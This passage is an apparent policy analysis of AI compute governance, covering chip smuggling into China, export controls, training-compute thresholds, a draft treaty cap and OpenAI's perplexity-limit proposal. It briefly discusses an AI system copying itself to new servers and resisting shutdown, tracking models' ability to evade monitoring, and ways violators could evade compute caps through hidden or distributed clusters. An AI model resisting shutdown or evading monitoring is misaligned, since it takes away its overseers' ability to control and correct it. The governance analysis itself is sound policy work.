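Nobody has a reliable total for AI chips smuggled into China. The best estimates come from trade records and criminal cases. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia from April 2024 through June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Stewart describes the gap of about $3 billion as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it, and customs records can differ for other reasons.

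*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three employees of the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. The alleged diversion alone is worth slightly more than the licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in its best-documented quarter. The two estimates may count some of the same servers. The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips.

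At $30,000 a chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000 chips, ignoring the cost of the rest of the servers. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 6 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A single developer with all the chips could do four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each taking four months. Smuggling on this scale wouldn't let China match American companies' total computing power, but it could help China a lot to reach a fixed level of ability.

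### How far behind China's chips are

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Stewart. China's own production hasn't made up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. They expect that output to stay about four years behind Nvidia's until 2030.

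The main reason is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Somala and Bye think Chinese equivalents are unlikely before 2030. Huawei is trying to make up for the lower density with larger chips, systems that connect thousands of them, and eventually circuits stacked in layers.

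High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make.

Some of this gap would exist even without export controls, because China's chip industry was already behind in 2022. But the controls are probably much of the reason it has lasted, since they block the machines and memory that would do most to close it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

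Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows the effect at one site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that its roughly 113,000 operating chips match 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, or about 5 percent using Epoch's higher figure of 1.5 million H100s for Colossus 2.

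Electricity doesn't limit Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power for computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt. A cluster of actual H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would provide about 800 per megawatt. At 40 percent utilization, the site would need around 11 months to perform as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training run, but about five weeks to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

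### Why the models are closer than the chips

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If ability depended only on compute, a developer with a 25th of the leader's compute would be about two years behind. Chinese models are much closer than that. Parekh relays an estimate by researchers at DeepSeek that the best of them trail American models by three to six months, which fits the four-month average lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

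Chinese developers have had more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they could also buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips. Catching up with the leading models also takes less computing power than developing them first, especially when a developer can use distillation. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if American companies completely stopped distillation. A company can also train a strong model with a small share of a country's chips if it gives up other uses for them.

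The shortage has slowed Chinese developers and made their work harder. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and poorly documented, and expects that developers who can get Western chips will prefer them for several more years.

A lack of compute may limit how many people Chinese companies can serve more than it limits how good their best models are. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. That gap is much wider than the gap in ability, which is a few months. Low prices and freely downloadable models probably explain part of the revenue gap, so it is only weak evidence of a chip shortage.

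Limiting a rival's chips and delaying it by some months may be worth a lot to a country competing for military or economic power, but it does less to contain a dangerous ability. GLM 5.3, the model that built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and anyone can download it. Four years of chip controls didn't prevent Z.ai from producing the model, and they can't undo its release.

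### What makes today's hardware easier to watch

Cold War customs officers had to find a few crates among thousands of containers, but a government trying to restrict AI can also target the factories that make the chips. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its leading chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced ones. Bills in the US Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling equipment to Chinese chipmakers. Having so few suppliers gives those governments unusual influence, but also makes the controls depend on their cooperation.

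The largest sites are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures to count the cooling units at Horinger and estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. At the others, water vapor and blurred fan blades suggested that the computers were running. The wide uncertainty range shows the method's limits. Analysts can tell from satellite pictures that a building uses a lot of power, but they have to infer which chips are inside.

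Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite pictures and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Researchers with no authority to inspect buildings could therefore locate nearly half of it. The rest is in places they have not yet covered, including smaller sites. Those smaller sites would matter more if a dangerous model needed only a few hundred chips.

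The largest sites are also becoming easier to spot, because the record for electric power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 300,000 at an Amazon site used by Anthropic in June 2025. Because computing power has grown faster than electricity use, a site with a fixed amount of computing power would need about 30 percent less electricity each year.

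### Who holds the compute

Ownership is concentrated too. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google and Meta together owned about a third, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The next table gives estimates of use, rather than ownership, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

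| Developer | Use in December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers' chips add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation at the time, which would put their share at 38 percent. If new chips take longer to install, the equivalent of only about 12 million was running, and their share was about half.

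The rest serves many purposes, such as choosing what people see on social media, running open-weight models, generating video and doing biological research. A rule that covered only the five developers would leave perhaps 10 million H100-equivalents unregulated. That is enough for 400 simultaneous four-month runs of 10^26 FLOP each, if the owners stopped using it for anything else. Regulating the owners of data centers would cover more of this computing power, though it would still miss many smaller owners. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large clusters.

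### Why a global limit is a different case

None of these controls was meant to stop the most advanced developers, so Chinese companies could learn from stronger American models and rent the newest chips abroad. A global limit would remove much of that help, and no country would be making unlimited numbers of better chips for smugglers to divert. A violator may therefore advance more slowly under a global limit than Chinese developers did under export controls.

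On the other hand, a global limit would require more of governments than export controls have. The United States restricted sales to rivals, at some cost to its chip companies, but it didn't restrict its own developers. Even so, it repeatedly raised the computer speed limits under commercial pressure, and it reversed or relaxed its AI chip policy twice between May 2025 and January 2026. A government that also had to restrict its own leading industry would probably face stronger pressure to relax the rules.

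The H200s in Hong Kong are the nearest thing to a test of control by both Washington and Beijing. Together they have more than seven times the estimated computing power of Horinger, and buyers in China wanted chips. Most of the H200s stayed in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval, even after Washington had agreed to the sales. Beijing did this to help its own chip industry, which a global limit would also have to restrain, so the case is weak evidence of whether China would accept such a limit. It does suggest that a government can keep large numbers of chips from its companies if it wants to, and that outside controls are much harder to enforce without that government's cooperation.

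## What models of compute limits predict

Compute thresholds apply to training runs, while export controls apply to chip sales. The milder thresholds require developers who exceed them to follow certain rules, and the strictest prohibit the run. Governments have adopted a few of the milder kind, and AI safety researchers have drafted a treaty with a strict one.

### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

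The costs in the table assume $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Cost of a run that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks | $14 million |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | The developer had to inform the government | $140 million |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 FLOP | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents | $140 million |
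| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may do the run | $1.4 million |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risks," and its rules for such models took effect in August 2025. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. California adopted the order's threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026, and New York has passed a similar law. California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

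*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would cap training compute at about three times that of GPT-3, which is less than a third of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

About half of all notable models have no compute estimate, so it is hard to count how many exceed each threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025 and had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June, so the number above the treaty's cap was probably between 30 and a few hundred. The first model it placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under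 other assumptions about investment, the projections ranged from 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The central projection for 2027 may prove too high, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

A government that wants to regulate only the leading developers has to raise its compute threshold as more companies reach it. If it instead wants to keep a particular ability out of reach, it has to lower the threshold, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling. If California leaves its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the law will eventually cover many models that are ordinary for their time and miss some dangerous ones trained with less compute.

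### How long until a small cluster is enough

A cap on training compute stops working for a given ability once somebody can produce that ability on a cluster too small to monitor. A simple formula estimates how long that takes:

years = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(g)

C is the training compute the ability needs now. B is the compute an unmonitored cluster provides in a year. The last term, g, is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the required compute each year.

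Suppose an ability now needs 10^26 FLOP and the largest unmonitored cluster has 16 H100s, as under the draft treaty. In a year at 40 percent utilization, that cluster performs

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The compute needed therefore has to fall 500-fold. If it falls threefold a year, that takes log 500 ÷ log 3, or about 5.7 years. The next table gives the years for other rates and starting points. The 2.1-fold rate is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large runs, and threefold to 60-fold is the range Barnett quotes. The 750 H100s in the last row are the most a data center can provide to Chinese companies before its chip supplier needs a license under the November 2026 export rule.

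| Compute needed now | Unmonitored cluster | 2.1× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 16 H100s | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 H100s | 8.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 16 H100s | 11.4 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 750 H100s | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The estimated wait depends most on the rate of progress. Researchers disagree about that rate so much that the estimate for 10^26 FLOP ranges from a year and a half to more than eight years. An error in the starting compute matters less. If progress is tenfold a year, an ability that needs ten times as much compute as people think arrives only a year later.

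These are the times until a violator could start the run, which would take another year. When methods improve fast, a violator can finish sooner by starting later and training for less time. At 60-fold progress, a violator who waited about 1.9 years and then trained for three months would finish after 2.1 years, compared with 2.5 years for one who started as soon as a year-long run would be enough.

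The wait would be longer if some new methods helped only in very large runs. If half of each year's progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from such methods, a small cluster would gain only a factor of √g each year, and every time in the table would double. A 10^26 FLOP ability would take 11.3 years to reach 16 H100s at the threefold rate and three years at the 60-fold rate.

Gundlach and colleagues found a rate of about 1.3-fold a year for very small runs. At that rate, the wait would be 24 years. A government shouldn't count on a wait that long, because even 16 H100s are enough for much larger runs.

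Better chips would shorten the wait. If the violator has a fixed budget and chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the 5.7-year wait falls to 4.2 years and the 1.5-year wait to 1.4. A rule that limited the number of chips instead of computing power would shorten the wait immediately, because 16 Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as 16 H100s. If progress is threefold a year, that difference takes almost a year off the wait.

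A large hidden cluster would weaken compute limits the most. Someone with 8,000 secret H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within a year using today's methods, without waiting for more efficient ones. Smugglers may already have brought more than ten times that many chips into China.

A violator might also link many small clusters over the internet, a technique called distributed training. A hundred permitted clusters of 16 H100s would together be enough once the compute required fell fivefold, which takes 1.5 years at threefold progress a year. The formula ignores some efficiency that linked clusters lose while waiting for data from one another. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of a cluster or its memory, or by having intelligence agencies look for such networks. Lowering the limits would make monitoring more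 intrusive.

The formula also assumes steady progress, with no minimum. Progress might slow down after governments had restricted the chips that researchers use.

### Would a cap slow the research too?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap on compute might also slow the discovery of more efficient ones, which would keep the cap effective for longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models these were based on. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

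| Innovation | What it does | Compute of the experiments | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the data needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

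A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied took a negligible number of operations. A server with eight H100s at 40 percent utilization could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about three and a half hours. ZeRO shows why Barnett measured hardware speed as well as the number of operations. Its inventors didn't have to train a model to the end, because the method doesn't change the result of the calculation, but they needed many chips to show that it worked.

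Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute caps. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A different cap, limiting total compute to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

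Half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, would have been well within both limits. DeepMind's work on dividing compute between parameters and data would not have fit within both, at least in the form it took. Training Chinchilla alone took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, three times what 16 H100s can do in a year. If a cap removed half of future progress on a logarithmic scale, it would double the waiting times in the earlier table, which could matter a lot to a government that wanted a few more years.

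The estimates are too low in some ways and too high in others. Papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out most of the failures. The first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale, and the totals omit the compute that developers later used to do so. But these researchers weren't trying to save compute. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments and given up on bad ideas sooner, and they might have turned to methods suited to small machines, the ones a regulator would worry about most. The study also leaves out post-training and anything that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic kept secret.

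Among innovations that took a substantial amount of compute, the total compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow progress more than the historical count suggests. But the growth may partly reflect researchers using the chips they had, so it doesn't show that discoveries needing little compute have run out.

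### Acting before a dangerous model exists

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help develop another model that could, or be modified to cause one. A model that automates AI research might therefore count as dangerous even if it refused to help with weapons. He thinks companies would be especially tempted to build that kind of model because its danger is less obvious.

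Ordinary training makes containment harder because developers keep copies of the parameters on many chips at once and save more copies as they go. Even if every chip kept a tamper-proof record, an engineer at the company might find a way to extract the parameters, and would find it much easier than an outside thief would.

A system that could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, or shutting down the internet, and adds that even these measures might fail.

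He examines the plan in the draft treaty. Governments would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory onward and ban training runs above the cap. People could keep using existing models, which would limit the agreement's cost.

The plan also restricts research, because research progress lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP is just low enough to prevent some dangerous ability. Under the formula, if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, governments would have to lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP within two years. A run of that size takes about five weeks on eight H100s and costs $14,000. If research limits slowed progress from tenfold to 1.5-fold a year, an ability that initially needs 10^26 FLOP would be within reach of a 16-chip cluster after about 15 years instead of 2.7. Barnett thinks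 that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

These would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may be a page of mathematics. Barnett suggests keeping track of the people who could make such advances and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks they are few enough that a government would struggle to hire many of them for a secret project unnoticed. But researchers could still move to a country that refused to cooperate, and military research programs would be hard to inspect. Monitoring researchers would also accomplish very little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

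Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, while a government can still reverse a refusal to allow inspections. Because nobody knows which model or method would make restraint impossible, he recommends that governments start tracking chips and capabilities now, without halting anything yet. This is a reasonable way to keep restraint possible, though a government that wasn't already worried might not accept the burden.

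Verification is also unsolved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, since secret data centers may be hard to find. They expect it to be much harder to confirm that a known data center isn't doing a prohibited run, especially if a well-funded state is trying to hide one. Most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of development. They remain fairly optimistic because inspectors with physical access can often do the same job, if governments let them in.

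### Objections to compute thresholds

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how much compute a model uses when it runs. A developer could train a model just below the cap and make up some of the lost capability by letting it reason for longer. If longer reasoning helped as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, developers would reach a given capability under the cap about two years sooner if training efficiency improved threefold a year, and one year sooner if it improved tenfold a year. A government could set a lower cap to allow for this, but it would have to guess how much future models would gain from longer reasoning. It could also monitor large-scale use, but that would miss 1,000 agents running on about 300 chips.

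Thresholds also affect harmless work. This is a minor problem under existing laws, because a company that can spend $140 million on one run can afford to write a safety report. It becomes more serious as more models cross the threshold, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to deal with a great many of them or raise the threshold. The treaty's cap would affect more harmless work, because many startups and some universities can afford a $1.4 million run, and most of them have no dangerous purpose. Barnett would allow some exceptions, such as training aimed at narrow and safe subjects, but inspectors would then have to confirm that each approved project kept to its stated purpose. He acknowledges in his 2025 paper that slower progress would delay benefits as well as risks.

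Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on compute could concentrate power and threaten privacy. The measures in *The Closing Window* partly support this concern. They include limiting small buyers' purchases of AI chips, so that these buyers would rent computing power from large data centers instead, and keeping the number of chip producers small. Whoever ran the monitoring system could see, and perhaps stop, much of what others did with AI.

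The usual reply is that power over AI is already concentrated. Five developers used at least 38 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a cap would restrict them more than anyone else. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence as they grow, so doing nothing might concentrate power too. This reply supports a cap better than it supports the monitoring needed to enforce one, because monitoring would give governments a new kind of control even if the companies lost power.

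Another objection is that governments could deal with dangers where they occur instead of restricting training. Laboratories can check who is ordering synthetic DNA, and software companies can fix flaws before criminals exploit them. These defenses would be useful under any policy, and they don't restrict beneficial uses of AI. The case for them is strongest when a harmful act requires something other than a computer, such as a biological sample. They do less to stop attacks like GLM 5.3's on Firefox, which work on people who haven't installed the latest fixes. They also wouldn't do much against a model whose main danger was its ability to develop a more dangerous successor.

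### What the Claude disclosure changes

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some people concluded that agreements based on compute were less likely to work, and backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposals of this kind. One such proposal, Plan A, would require developers to publish their advances in training methods. Plan A treats this as safe because every cluster large enough to use the methods would be monitored. backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or might be already.

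Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Anthropic had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 and had since found methods about three times as efficient. Repeating Fable 5 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. Another commenter thought the main lesson was that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

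By this formula, if an ability needs 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, the wait until it reaches a small cluster would be one year shorter at threefold annual progress, about six months shorter at tenfold and three months shorter at 60-fold. That is a meaningful loss of time, but 10^26 FLOP is still 500 times what 16 H100s can do in a year. Each further threefold reduction in the compute needed would shorten the wait by the same amount again.

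This problem is most serious for the state laws, whose threshold is higher than the compute used to train some models that led the field. It matters less for the draft treaty, whose cap is a hundred times lower. Plan A has an additional problem, because compulsory publication would give violators the methods that small groups now lack.

### Limiting prediction error instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure, perplexity, that takes better methods into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI's abilities come mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should track how well their models do it. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two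 equally likely tokens. Its loss would be the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have endorsed agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

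Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity doesn't have to be tightened as methods improve. A developer who learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute still faces the same limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better basis than compute for pacing AI development.

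But companies can't yet compare their numbers. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the models' losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies also test their models on different texts.

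Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December by publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss alone has serious drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) describes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The most obvious is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

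The same pattern appears in Anthropic's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. The test settings varied between models, so small differences may mean little, but a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and o1 is harder to dismiss.

Loss can also fall faster without ability improving faster. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in measured ability. Researchers don't agree on why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer could therefore know exactly how far a model was from the limit without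 knowing what the model would be able to do when it got there.

Kaplan also warns that developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing the training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as capable. Honest developers might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Anthropic also pointed out, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. A cap on compute has the same weakness unless it comes with limits on research.

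Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal work. These measures are closer to what people fear, but most require a finished model. If Barnett is right that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists, tests of finished models help only when each model is a good guide to the next. Loss has the advantage that developers can forecast it from smaller runs before they start a large one.

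A limit based on perplexity would suit a few companies that already want to slow down and are willing to share their results. It would not replace a limit on compute in an agreement between governments that distrust each other. An inspector can count the chips at a site and work out the largest training run they could do, but only the developer can measure a secret model's perplexity.
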